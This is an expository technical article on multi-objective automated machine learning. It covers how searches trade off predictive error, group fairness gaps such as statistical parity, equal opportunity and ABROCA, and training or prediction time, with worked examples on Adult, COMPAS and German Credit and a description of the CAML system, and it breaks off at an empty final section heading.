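# Multi-objective optimisation of predictive performance, fairness and runtime in automated machine learning

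## How automated machine learning searches, and why one objective is not enough

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches for a machine-learning pipeline suited to a dataset. The user supplies a table of examples and a measure of quality, and the software tries many pipelines and returns the one with the best score. Traditionally, the score is a single number such as accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Multi-objective AutoML uses several measures at once, such as accuracy, how differently a model treats men and women, and how long it takes to train.

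### What the software chooses

A pipeline is the chain of steps that leads from a raw table to a prediction. With a table of people, one step might fill in missing values, another might turn occupations into numbers, and a final step might fit a model such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, distinguish model parameters from hyperparameters. The learning algorithm finds model parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, during training. Hyperparameters, such as the depth of a tree or the learning rate, must be set before training starts. One complete choice of steps, model type and hyperparameters is a configuration, and the configurations that the software may try make up its search space.

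Search spaces are awkward because they mix numerical and categorical hyperparameters, many of which exist only when another hyperparameter takes a certain value. For example, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between classes) can use different kernels, which determine the boundary's form. One kernel needs a width and another needs a polynomial degree, and neither setting applies to the other kernel. The model type can itself be a hyperparameter at the top of this hierarchy. Choosing an algorithm and choosing its settings then become a single search problem, known as combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, trace that formulation to Thornton and colleagues in 2013.

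No formula gives the error of the model that a configuration will produce, so the software has to train the model and measure its error. This requires three separate sets of data. The software fits each model on the training data and compares configurations by their scores on the validation data, which are not used for fitting. The test data are kept aside until the search is over, then used to evaluate the selected model. A configuration that comes out best among several hundred does so partly by luck on the validation data, so its validation score overstates its performance on new data.

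A single validation set can still give misleading scores. Cross-validation reduces this problem by splitting the data into, say, eight parts, using each part once for validation and averaging the eight scores. This requires fitting the model eight times. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 model types on 51 tables in this way. Using a single validation set instead made every model look much worse than it was and favoured models that already average over several versions of themselves. Estimates of differences between groups are even less reliable than estimates of overall accuracy, because each group supplies only some of the rows.

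### The search loop

Nearly all AutoML systems that search run some version of the same loop:

1. Propose a configuration.
2. Train the pipeline on the training data.
3. Score it on the validation data.
4. Add the configuration and its scores to the archive, the record of everything tried so far, and return to step 1 until the budget of hours or trials runs out.

Training usually takes most of the time. Erickson and colleagues tried 200 random configurations for most model types. With eight-fold cross-validation, that means 1,600 fits per model type before any repetition. Search methods differ in how they use the archive to choose which configuration to train next.

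Random search draws each configuration from the search space without using the results of earlier ones. The older alternative, grid search, tries all combinations of a few preset values, and *IMPROVE* (2025) repeats the common finding that random search explores the space better. If only one of three hyperparameters matters, a grid with five values for each uses 125 fits to test five values of that hyperparameter, while 125 random draws test 125. Random search also needs no assumptions about the search space, and as Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, it approaches the best configuration as the budget grows. It remains the baseline for judging more sophisticated methods.

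Evolutionary search keeps a population of configurations and creates new ones from the better members. It changes a setting at random (mutation) or combines settings from two parents (crossover), and the fitter offspring replace the weaker members. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, ran each search for 30 minutes with a population of 25 pipelines. They chose each parent as the best of three candidates and always kept the best pipeline for the next generation. According to Karl and colleagues, evolutionary methods usually need more trials than Bayesian optimisation. However, they produce batches of configurations that several machines can train at the same time, and they easily handle categorical and conditional settings.

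Bayesian optimisation puts the archive to the fullest use. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of an untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. A second formula, the acquisition function, turns prediction and uncertainty into a priority for the next trial. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, build on a widely used one, expected improvement:

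EI(x) = E[max(0, f_best − f(x))]

Here f_best is the lowest error so far and f(x) is the uncertain error of configuration x. Suppose f_best is 0.150. The surrogate predicts an error of 0.149 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.160 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.020. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, expected improvement is about 0.0011 for A and 0.0040 for B. The search tries B next, although its predicted error is higher, because the prediction is uncertain enough that B's actual error could be well below f_best.

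The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions. Cruz and colleagues note that its computation grows with the cube of the number of trials and that the standard version cannot handle categorical variables. A random forest can replace it and is better suited to the branching search spaces of AutoML.

### Adult and COMPAS

Researchers test fairness-aware systems on a small number of datasets, and Adult and COMPAS are the most popular, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021). The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The official description, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 rows and 14 attributes, including age, education, occupation, race and sex. About 24% of the people earn more than the threshold and are the positive cases. Perrone and colleagues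 use sex as the protected attribute, so they measure fairness by comparing groups defined by sex.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the rows of the Adult dataset to a supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey. In that year, the dataset's income threshold of 50,000 dollars was at the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States, but at the 89th percentile among women. A model that never predicted a high income for women would therefore be correct for about 89% of them. This explains why a standard logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) reached 85% accuracy overall but 92.7% on women. High accuracy for a group does not show that the model treats the group's high earners well.

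Ding and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and varied the threshold from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars. The differences between groups changed a good deal with the threshold, as did the accuracy lost in removing them. Equalising the groups reduced accuracy significantly more with a threshold near 25,000 dollars than with one near 50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by improving fairness elsewhere. Ding and colleagues offer newer census data as a replacement, including an income task with more than 1.6 million people, but the old dataset is still in use in 2026.

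COMPAS is a commercial risk score from the company Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS dataset comes from the ProPublica journalists who audited the score. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. Their published counts cover 7,214 defendants. If medium and high scores are treated as predictions of reoffending, the score was right for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. But among those who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica reported that Northpointe disputes the analysis. AutoML researchers instead use the data to build new models that predict recidivism. Perrone and colleagues add that such prediction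 is itself highly contested, and that they chose the dataset only because it is a popular benchmark.

### What accuracy leaves out

The COMPAS counts concern one fixed score, but an AutoML system chooses among thousands of candidates, and models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in other respects. Perrone and colleagues trained random forests on a recidivism task with randomly drawn hyperparameters. Moving from one configuration to another lowered accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 and cut the gap between groups from 0.13 to 0.04. Cruz and colleagues saw the same on a larger scale, with 10,000 configurations of five learning algorithms on each of three datasets. The fairness metric varied widely at any level of predictive performance. A search that optimises only accuracy will choose a model that is 0.001 more accurate however large its gap, so the fairness of the result is largely a matter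 of chance.

Running time varies even more. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 98 datasets, with accuracy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset. Random forests and the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, both averaged 0.76, but the random forest took an average of 0.35 seconds to train per 1,000 rows and the transformer took 27.67 seconds, about 79 times as long. On the Adult dataset, *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) reports 84.8% accuracy for logistic regression and 84.9% for a neural network, although the neural network took 635 nanoseconds per prediction and logistic regression took 63.

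Neural networks have since become more accurate. Erickson and colleagues found that the best of them now match or beat boosted trees (sequences of small trees that correct one another's errors) if one tunes them and combines several configurations. Model families still differ in runtime, however. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, neural networks had the highest median training times, and pre-trained foundation models made predictions much more slowly than the other families.

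Optimising fairness or speed alone would be no better. A model that predicts a low income for everyone in Adult takes almost no time to train, treats men and women identically and is right 76% of the time, but it is useless because it never identifies a high earner. Simões and Correia guard against this with a score that rewards pipelines for finding positive cases.

### The problem as a vector

Let x be a configuration and X the search space. For Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the task is to minimise over all x in X the vector

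f(x) = (error(x), DSP(x), DEO(x), DFP(x), time(x))

The error is the share of wrong predictions. DSP is the absolute difference between men and women in the share predicted to be high earners. DEO is the same difference among people who are high earners, and DFP is the same difference among people who are not. The last component may be training time or prediction time. A user can drop components or add others. Karl and colleagues state the general problem for any number m of criteria, all to be minimised, which is why error is used instead of accuracy.

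Minimising a vector of objectives is different from minimising a single score. The model that predicts a low income for everyone has the vector (0.24, 0, 0, 0, almost 0). Logistic regression has an error of about 0.15, but it takes longer to train and will generally show some gap between the sexes, so neither vector is smaller in every component. The solution is therefore in general a set of configurations, called the Pareto front, that no other configuration dominates. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Search methods are affected too, because expected improvement is calculated from the best score so far and evolutionary search selects the fitter parents. With vectors, neither the best score nor the fitter parent is defined without an additional rule.

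### From several objectives to fairness

Researchers worked on such rules long before they applied them to fairness. Weerts and colleagues cite 2005 work by Igel that tuned models while accounting for resource consumption, and Knowles published ParEGO, a Bayesian method for several objectives, around the same time. The well-known AutoML systems of the next decade mostly optimised for predictive performance. Auto-WEKA (2013) used Bayesian optimisation to choose the algorithm and hyperparameters together, and Auto-sklearn (2015) also used results from earlier datasets and combined several models into one predictor. TPOT (2016), which evolves pipelines by genetic programming, already balanced performance against pipeline size.

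Fairness became a search objective in 2019, when *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC* (Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that tunes boosted trees for whichever criteria the user selects, including fairness and prediction time. Chakraborty and colleagues tuned hyperparameters for fairness in the same year. Over the next two years, Schmucker and colleagues, and then Cruz and colleagues, added multi-fidelity search, which tests configurations with little compute before training the promising ones in full. Perrone and colleagues instead searched for the most accurate model whose fairness gap stays below a fixed limit. In 2021, Wu and Wang extended the AutoML system FLAML so that it chooses during the search between trying a new pipeline and reducing the bias of a promising one.

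Doubts about using AutoML for fairness arose early. After presenting their paper, Pfisterer and colleagues added a paragraph warning that mathematical criteria alone cannot achieve fairness. Weerts and colleagues recommend the name "fairness-aware AutoML" over "fair AutoML" for the same reason. More recent systems have mainly widened the search space. Simões and Correia let the search select rows and columns of the training data as well as the model, and *FairRF* (2026) evolves the hyperparameters of a random forest together with changes to the data. Multi-objective systems are still the exception. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) calls them "emerging" and single-objective AutoML "traditional".

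## Group fairness metrics as objectives

A search can minimise unfairness only if it can compute a measure of unfairness for each configuration. Group fairness metrics provide this measure by comparing a rate, such as the share of people a model selects for a loan, between groups that differ in a protected attribute like sex or race. Researchers have proposed many of these metrics, and a model with a small gap in one rate can have a large gap in another.

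### Three rates and their gaps

Let S be a person's group (0 or 1), Y the true outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction, where 1 is the positive class. Three rates describe how a model treats group s:

- The selection rate, SR_s = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s), is the share of the group that the model predicts to be positive.
- The true positive rate, TPR_s = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s), is the same share among people who really are positive.
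- The false positive rate, FPR_s = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s), is the same share among people who are not.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A trained model almost never meets such a criterion exactly, so a search minimises the size of the violation. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*, use DSP, DEO and DFP as objectives. In terms of the three rates, these gaps are:

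DSP = |SR_0 − SR_1|

DEO = |TPR_0 − TPR_1|

DFP = |FPR_0 − FPR_1|

Measuring equalised odds requires both DEO and DFP. Some researchers merge them into one value. For example, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students know, reports the larger of the two.

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, give an example with 100 loan applicants, where a positive prediction means that the model expects the person to repay. The gaps follow directly from their counts:

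| | Orange group (60 people) | Blue group (40 people) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 20 | |
| Selection rate | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 | DSP = 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 | DEO = 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 | DFP = 0.20 |

Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity permits a lender to approve reliable applicants in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalised odds allows a perfect predictor, because a model without errors has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. However, Weerts and colleagues point out that equalised odds preserves any bias in the recorded outcomes, for example when arrest records reflect biased policing. Statistical parity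 ignores the recorded outcomes, so it can move a model away from the status quo.

The importance of a gap also depends on what the positive class is. In lending, a true positive is a reliable applicant who gets a loan, so DEO measures unequal opportunity. In COMPAS, the positive class is reoffending, and DFP measures the disparity that ProPublica reported. Some gaps are also hard to measure. As Garg and colleagues note, a lender usually learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can always calculate selection rates but cannot calculate true or false positive rates for all applicants.

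### ABROCA: comparing scores at every threshold

DSP, DEO and DFP judge final decisions, so they depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, covers all thresholds at once. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves:

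ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_0(t) − ROC_1(t)| dt

Here t is the false positive rate and ROC_s(t) is the true positive rate for group s at t. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) gives the metric's range as 0 to 1, with lower values indicating greater fairness.

The absolute value matters when the curves cross. Suppose group 0's curve jumps to 0.5 at t = 0 and then rises linearly to 1, while group 1's curve rises linearly from 0 to 1 at t = 0.5 and stays there. Both have an AUC of 0.75, so the AUC gap is 0, but ABROCA is about 0.17. The model finds positives better in group 0 when the threshold is strict, and in group 1 when it is lenient. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) reports simulations in which the groups' curves differed only through their AUC. ABROCA approached the AUC gap as samples grew, but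 chance alone inflated it in small samples.

Groups can receive unequal decisions even when ABROCA is 0. If a model ranks people equally well in both groups but scores everyone in one group 0.2 lower, the ROC curves are identical. With a single threshold, the model will still select fewer people from that group, and DSP, DEO and DFP can all be large.

### Several groups and intersections

With more than two groups, a search can minimise the difference between the highest and the lowest rate:

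gap = max_s r_s − min_s r_s

where r_s is the selection rate, true positive rate or false positive rate of group s. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) applies this to selection rates and also gives the average difference over all pairs of groups. For two groups, both versions reduce to DSP. The maximum changes only if the highest or lowest rate changes, so a search that minimises it gets no credit for bringing the groups in the middle closer together. The average does give credit for that, but it can look small when one group is far from the rest.

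A third option is to compare every group with the largest one. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* does this and requires at least 20 students per group. This method can understate the gap between two smaller groups. If the largest group has a rate of 0.4 and two others have rates of 0.3 and 0.5, each differs from the largest by 0.1, but they differ from each other by 0.2.

The same formula applies to intersections of attributes, such as sex and race together. Suppose four subgroups are the same size, and a model selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women in racial group X, and 30% of the men and 50% of the women in group Y. It then selects 40% of each sex and 40% of each racial group, so DSP is 0 for sex and 0 for race, but 0.20 across the four subgroups. The gap across intersections is always at least as large as the gap for either attribute alone, because the rate for men, for example, is a weighted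 average of the rates for the subgroups of men.

Combining protected attributes quickly increases the number of subgroups. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten, and the smallest may have so few people that sampling error determines the maximum gap. Weerts and colleagues warn that if an AutoML system does not support intersections, its users may ignore them.

### Why the gaps cannot all reach zero

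The base rate π_s of a group is the share of its members who are actually positive. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. DEO and DFP are therefore 0. Of 1,000 people in group A, the classifier selects 400 of the 500 positives and 50 of the 500 negatives. Of 1,000 people in group B, it selects 160 of the 200 positives and 80 of the 800 negatives. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.24, so DSP is 0.21.

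This follows from the fact that a group's selection rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by the base rate:

SR_s = π_s × TPR_s + (1 − π_s) × FPR_s

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

DSP = |TPR − FPR| × |π_0 − π_1|

In the example, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The product is 0 only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier selects positives and negatives at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about the label. Garg and colleagues derive the same equation and conclude that such a classifier is possible but not particularly useful.

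Better predictions make DSP larger here. A perfect classifier has TPR = 1 and FPR = 0, so its DSP equals the whole difference in base rates, 0.30. Any two of the three gaps can still be 0 at the same time. The table shows what happens to the third, assuming that groups A and B are the same size:

| Classifier | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Error | DSP | DEO | DFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
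| Equal TPR and FPR | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal selection rate and TPR | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.08, 0.35 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Equal selection rate and FPR | 0.4, 0.85 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Selects nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these five classifiers dominates another on the four objectives, so a search that found only these five would return all of them, including the perfect classifier and the useless one.

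Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove a more general equation that holds even when the groups' error rates differ:

SR_0 − SR_1 = π_0 (TPR_0 − TPR_1) + (1 − π_0)(FPR_0 − FPR_1) + (π_0 − π_1)(TPR_1 − FPR_1)

It also applies when the gaps are small but not 0. If DSP, DEO and DFP are all at most ε, the last term is at most 2ε in size. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and a limit of 0.05 on each gap, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, in either group, compared with 0.7 for the classifier in the example. Modest limits on all three gaps can therefore remove most of a model's predictive power.

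The best-known impossibility results concern other combinations of criteria. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) deals with predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be equally reliable in each group, as measured by the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = s). In the example, this value is 400/450 = 0.89 in group A and 160/240 = 0.67 in group B. The paper proves that if base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. Garg and colleagues note that perfect prediction is an exception.

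*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for three conditions on probability scores. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive. The average score of positive people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of negative people. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and an approximate version of the theorem covers conditions that nearly hold. Perfect prediction removes the conflict between these conditions, but not the one between DSP, DEO and DFP.

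These theorems explain much of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica criticised the scores for unequal error rates, while later analyses found them equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be correct, and no imperfect score could have met both criteria unless the groups had reoffended at the same rate.

### The constant classifier

Any constant classifier, such as the model that predicts a low income for everyone in Adult, has a DSP, DEO and DFP of 0, whatever the base rates. The rates they compare are all 0 in every group if the classifier selects nobody, and all 1 if it selects everybody. ABROCA is also 0, because a constant score gives every group the same diagonal ROC curve. Predictive parity is an exception, because selecting everybody gives each group a positive predictive value equal to its base rate, which leaves a gap of 0.30 in the example, and selecting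 nobody leaves the value undefined.

A constant classifier has zero gaps, the lowest possible value, so only a model that also has zero gaps and makes fewer errors can displace it from the Pareto front. If the search minimises DSP, DEO and DFP together and the base rates differ, no such model exists for the constant classifier that predicts the more common class, so that classifier is always on the true front. Adding further gaps of this kind cannot remove it. A search is likely to find it, since a decision tree that is not allowed to split or a model with extreme regularisation (a penalty on complexity) makes the same prediction for everyone. To exclude it, the user has to set a minimum level of predictive performance or discard that end of the front afterwards.

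Nearly constant models benefit too. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the selection rates from 0.45 and 0.24 to 0.045 and 0.024. DSP falls from 0.21 to 0.021, although the model still selects group A almost twice as often as group B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one stays at 53%, below the 80% used in the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, which Hardt and colleagues describe. Perrone and colleagues found that stronger regularisation correlated with smaller gaps. Some of that correlation may arise because more strongly regularised models distinguish less between people in general.

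A gap can also close because predictions get worse for just one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example with risk scores for defendants and a detention threshold of 25%. Degrading the scores of Black defendants equalised the groups' false positive rates, but only once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. At that point, which Black defendants were detained depended largely on chance rather than risk. Weerts and colleagues note that raising the false positive rate of the better-off group can also close the gap. They expect extreme cases to be rare on a Pareto front, because these reduce accuracy too much, but warn that milder ones are hard to detect.

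### Metrics that conflict and metrics that overlap

Some group fairness metrics always have the same value. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, so its gap between groups equals DEO. Likewise, the gap in true negative rates equals DFP, which is sometimes called predictive equality. Other metrics are redundant given the objectives already in the search. For example, adding the larger of DEO and DFP as an objective leaves the Pareto front unchanged, because a configuration that is at least as good as another on both is also at least as good on their maximum.

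Whether DSP adds anything to DEO and DFP depends on the base rates. If they are equal, the last term of Rivas and Frank's equation is 0, and the difference in selection rates is a weighted average of the other two differences. DSP then cannot exceed the larger of DEO and DFP, so a search that keeps both small has little need for DSP. A small DSP, however, does not imply that DEO and DFP are small. Rivas and Frank construct a case with base rates of 0.5 in which a classifier selects exactly the positives in one group and exactly the negatives in the other. It selects half of each group, so DSP is 0, but DEO is 1.

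If base rates differ, the same metrics can improve together at first and conflict later. For the loan applicants above, the three terms of the equation are 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, which add up to the DSP of 0.30. Most of this comes from unequal error rates, so a search that reduces DEO and DFP will also reduce DSP. The metrics conflict only over the last 0.03 or so. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, they conflict from the start, because DEO and DFP are already 0 and lowering DSP means either raising one of them or making the predictions less informative.

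Rivas and Frank observed such a conflict on Adult. They trained models to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs, with and without a limit on a smoothed version of DSP. On unaltered data, the limit cut a small neural network's DSP from 18.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The true positive rate was 8.7 points higher for men without the limit and 8.7 points higher for women with it. DEO is an absolute value, so a search that minimised it would have found no difference between these averages. For logistic regression, the gap in true positive rate went from 17.3 points in favour of men to 3.0 points in favour of women. These are averages over three runs that varied by about 5 points, so the reversal is more convincing for the neural network.

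An average of several fairness gaps, like the one Simões and Correia use, would hide a trade-off in which one gap grows while another shrinks. Separate objectives keep the trade-off visible. Schmucker and colleagues accept that satisfying every definition of fairness perfectly is no better than assigning labels at random, but they see value in showing how far a model can satisfy several at once. Perrone and colleagues would leave the choice of definitions to people.

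### Six metrics on German Credit

Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues, in *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, examined how accuracy trades off against six fairness metrics. They predicted who is a good credit risk in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with sex as the protected attribute. The metrics were DSP, DEO, DFP, the gap in positive predictive value, the gap in accuracy, and treatment equality, which compares the groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives. Treatment equality is an awkward objective because, as *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* notes, it is unbounded if a group has no false positives.

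The baseline was an ordinary logistic regression, which was trained 30 times and obtained an accuracy of 75%. Each of six separate searches then used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for several objectives, to maximise accuracy and minimise one of the gaps. The searches evolved the weights of the logistic regression instead of its hyperparameters, with a population of 40, 10 offspring at a time and 50,000 iterations.

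| Metric | Average baseline gap | Largest gap on the front | Accuracy range, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (DSP) | 0.118 | 0.02 | |
| True positive rate (DEO) | 0.079 | 0.0007 | |
| False positive rate (DFP) | 0.178 | 0.07 | 70–72% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.056 | 0.01 | 75–77% |
| Accuracy | 0.049 | negligible | |
| Treatment equality | 0.454 | 0.02 | |

Chowdhry and colleagues conclude that only DFP involves a real trade-off with accuracy, and that the other five searches found models that are both accurate and fair. They also tested the baseline against a threshold of 6 percentage points from earlier work. They list DFP and the accuracy gap as passing, but their figures show that the predictive value gap, at 0.056, passes instead of DFP. In t-tests, all six baseline differences between men and women were significant.

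The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because each search minimised a single gap and left the other five unconstrained. The metrics can also conflict only slightly on this dataset. The baseline figures imply base rates of about 0.72 for men and 0.64 for women, and the model's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by only about 0.35. By the formula for DSP, a model with that difference and equal error rates for men and women would have a DSP of only about 0.03. The conflict would be greater for datasets with a larger difference in base rates, or for models that predict better.

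The one trade-off they found is also less certain than it looks. All six searches had the same accuracy objective and the same kind of model, so the most accurate model should appear at the end of every front. The search with predictive value reached 77% accuracy, but the search with DFP reached only 72%, which is below the baseline. Unless the searches used different data, the DFP search probably missed the more accurate part of its front. At the other end of that front, the models with no gap were about 70% accurate, roughly what approving every applicant would achieve. Chowdhry and colleagues do not state whether they measured the fronts on data held back from the search. This matters most for the smallest gaps, because a search that adjusts weights for 50,000 iterations can match two rates almost exactly on the data used in the search without matching them for new applicants.

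## Runtime as an objective, a limit and a cost

The last component of the vector f(x) is time. Unlike fairness, it has an agreed unit, but it is still complicated to handle. An AutoML user may care about three different runtimes, a search can use each of them in several ways, and measured times are less reliable than one might expect.

### Training time, prediction time and search time

Training time is how long it takes to fit one model. It matters most where the data keep changing. Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan (2023), in *AutoML in Heavily Constrained Applications*, give the example of fraud detection for high-frequency transactions, where a model may need constant retraining. Prediction time is how long a trained model takes to process new cases. It matters to makers of driverless cars, whose models have to process camera images as they arrive, and to makers of phone apps. Search time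 is how long the whole run takes, and it matters to the data scientist waiting for the result.

If a search tries n configurations with k-fold cross-validation, the three are related roughly as follows:

search time ≈ n × k × (t_train + t_val) / p + t_choose

Here t_train is the training time, t_val is the time to predict the validation rows, p is the speed-up from running trials in parallel, and t_choose is the time the optimiser spends choosing configurations. With 200 configurations, eight folds and 2 seconds to fit and validate each fold, the trials take 53 minutes on one processor.

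The search runs once, but the model makes predictions for as long as it is in use. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, cite Amazon Web Services as saying that prediction can account for up to 90% of the cost of machine-learning computation. In one experiment, they searched for the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) at which a language model used the least energy. The search took 264 seconds and used 18.61 watt-hours. The batch size it found saved 13.95 joules per token (piece of text) compared with processing inputs one at a time, so the savings made up for the energy used in the search after 4,802 tokens.

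Models for tabular data, however, are often so fast that switching to a faster one saves less time than the extra search takes. On the Adult dataset, logistic regression saves 572 nanoseconds per prediction compared with the neural network mentioned earlier. If finding the faster model took an extra hour of search, the user would need to make more than six billion predictions to save an hour.

### What a search can do with time

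Suppose a search has tried three configurations:

| Configuration | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 60 s |
| B | 0.152 | 2 s |
| C | 0.170 | 0.1 s |

If training time is an objective, all three are on the Pareto front, and the user can see that the last 0.002 of accuracy takes an extra 58 seconds. If it is a limit of 10 seconds, the search returns B. The search can also divide by time when it chooses what to try next, so that if two configurations look equally promising, it tries the faster one first. Finally, time can be the budget for the whole search. Ten minutes is enough for 10 trials as slow as A or 300 as fast as B. But a budget alone gives fast models no advantage in the final comparison, so a search for the lowest error would still return A.

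Runtime is by far most commonly used as a budget. In the system by Pfisterer and colleagues, for example, the user sets a number of iterations or a length of time and can extend the search later if the Pareto front is not good enough.

*Resource-Aware Pareto-Optimal Automated Machine Learning Platform* describes a system that searches for neural networks to classify images, with accuracy and prediction speed as objectives and a limit on memory. A separate model or formula predicts whether a candidate network will exceed the limit. If it predicts that the candidate will, the system multiplies the candidate's acquisition value by 0 and never trains it. This works for memory because a network's design largely determines its size. Training time is harder to limit in this way because it is usually known only after the model has been trained.

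### CAML: limits on time, size and fairness

CAML, the system built by Neutatz and colleagues, accepts limits on training time, prediction time, the size of the pipeline in memory, and unfairness as measured by equal opportunity. The user must also limit the search time. Within these limits, CAML maximises balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the accuracies for each class. It gives each configuration the score

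score = −Σ Δc_i + [Σ Δc_i = 0] × BA

where Δc_i is the amount by which the configuration breaks limit i. The square bracket equals 1 if the configuration meets every limit and 0 otherwise. A configuration that breaks a limit therefore has a negative score, and one that meets them all has its balanced accuracy as its score.

The sum can weight violations unevenly because the limits have different units. Suppose training may take at most 10 seconds and DEO may be at most 0.05. A model that takes 12 seconds and meets the fairness limit scores −2, while a model that meets the time limit but has a DEO of 0.15 scores −0.10. Unless the system rescales the distances, the search will penalise an extra 2 seconds far more than a DEO three times the limit.

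A limit on training time can shorten the search. CAML first trains a configuration on ten rows per class, then repeatedly doubles the number of rows. Training time and pipeline size only grow as rows are added, so CAML can abandon a configuration as soon as it exceeds the limit on either. A fairness gap can shrink or grow with more data, so a configuration that violates a fairness limit on a small sample may still meet it on a larger one.

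CAML also adapts its search space to the dataset and the limits. A random forest, trained on 6,915 earlier examples, predicts which of the 302 available hyperparameters are worth searching. With 10 seconds of search time, CAML searched an average of 51 of them and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.57 on 39 test datasets, compared with 0.43 when it searched the full space. After five minutes it matched Auto-Sklearn 2, a newer version of Auto-sklearn, at 0.74. After an hour Auto-Sklearn 2 reached 0.81, compared with 0.77 for CAML.

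These short searches depend on earlier computing. Neutatz and colleagues spent two weeks generating the examples and another two weeks preparing a pool of promising search set-ups. This preparation is reasonable for a system with many users, but it is not counted in the user's search time.

The limits on pipeline size, prediction time and training time were the three most important inputs to the random forest that picks the set-up. The fairness limit ranked seventh. Neutatz and colleagues note that fairness depends more on the dataset, and that the forest would need more information about the data to account for it. They report that CAML outperformed the other systems when they imposed limits. Of the systems described here, it is the closest to a search over accuracy, fairness and time. But its user has to set the limits in advance and receives a single solution, which doesn't show how much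 accuracy a slightly looser limit would have allowed.

### Why measured time is awkward

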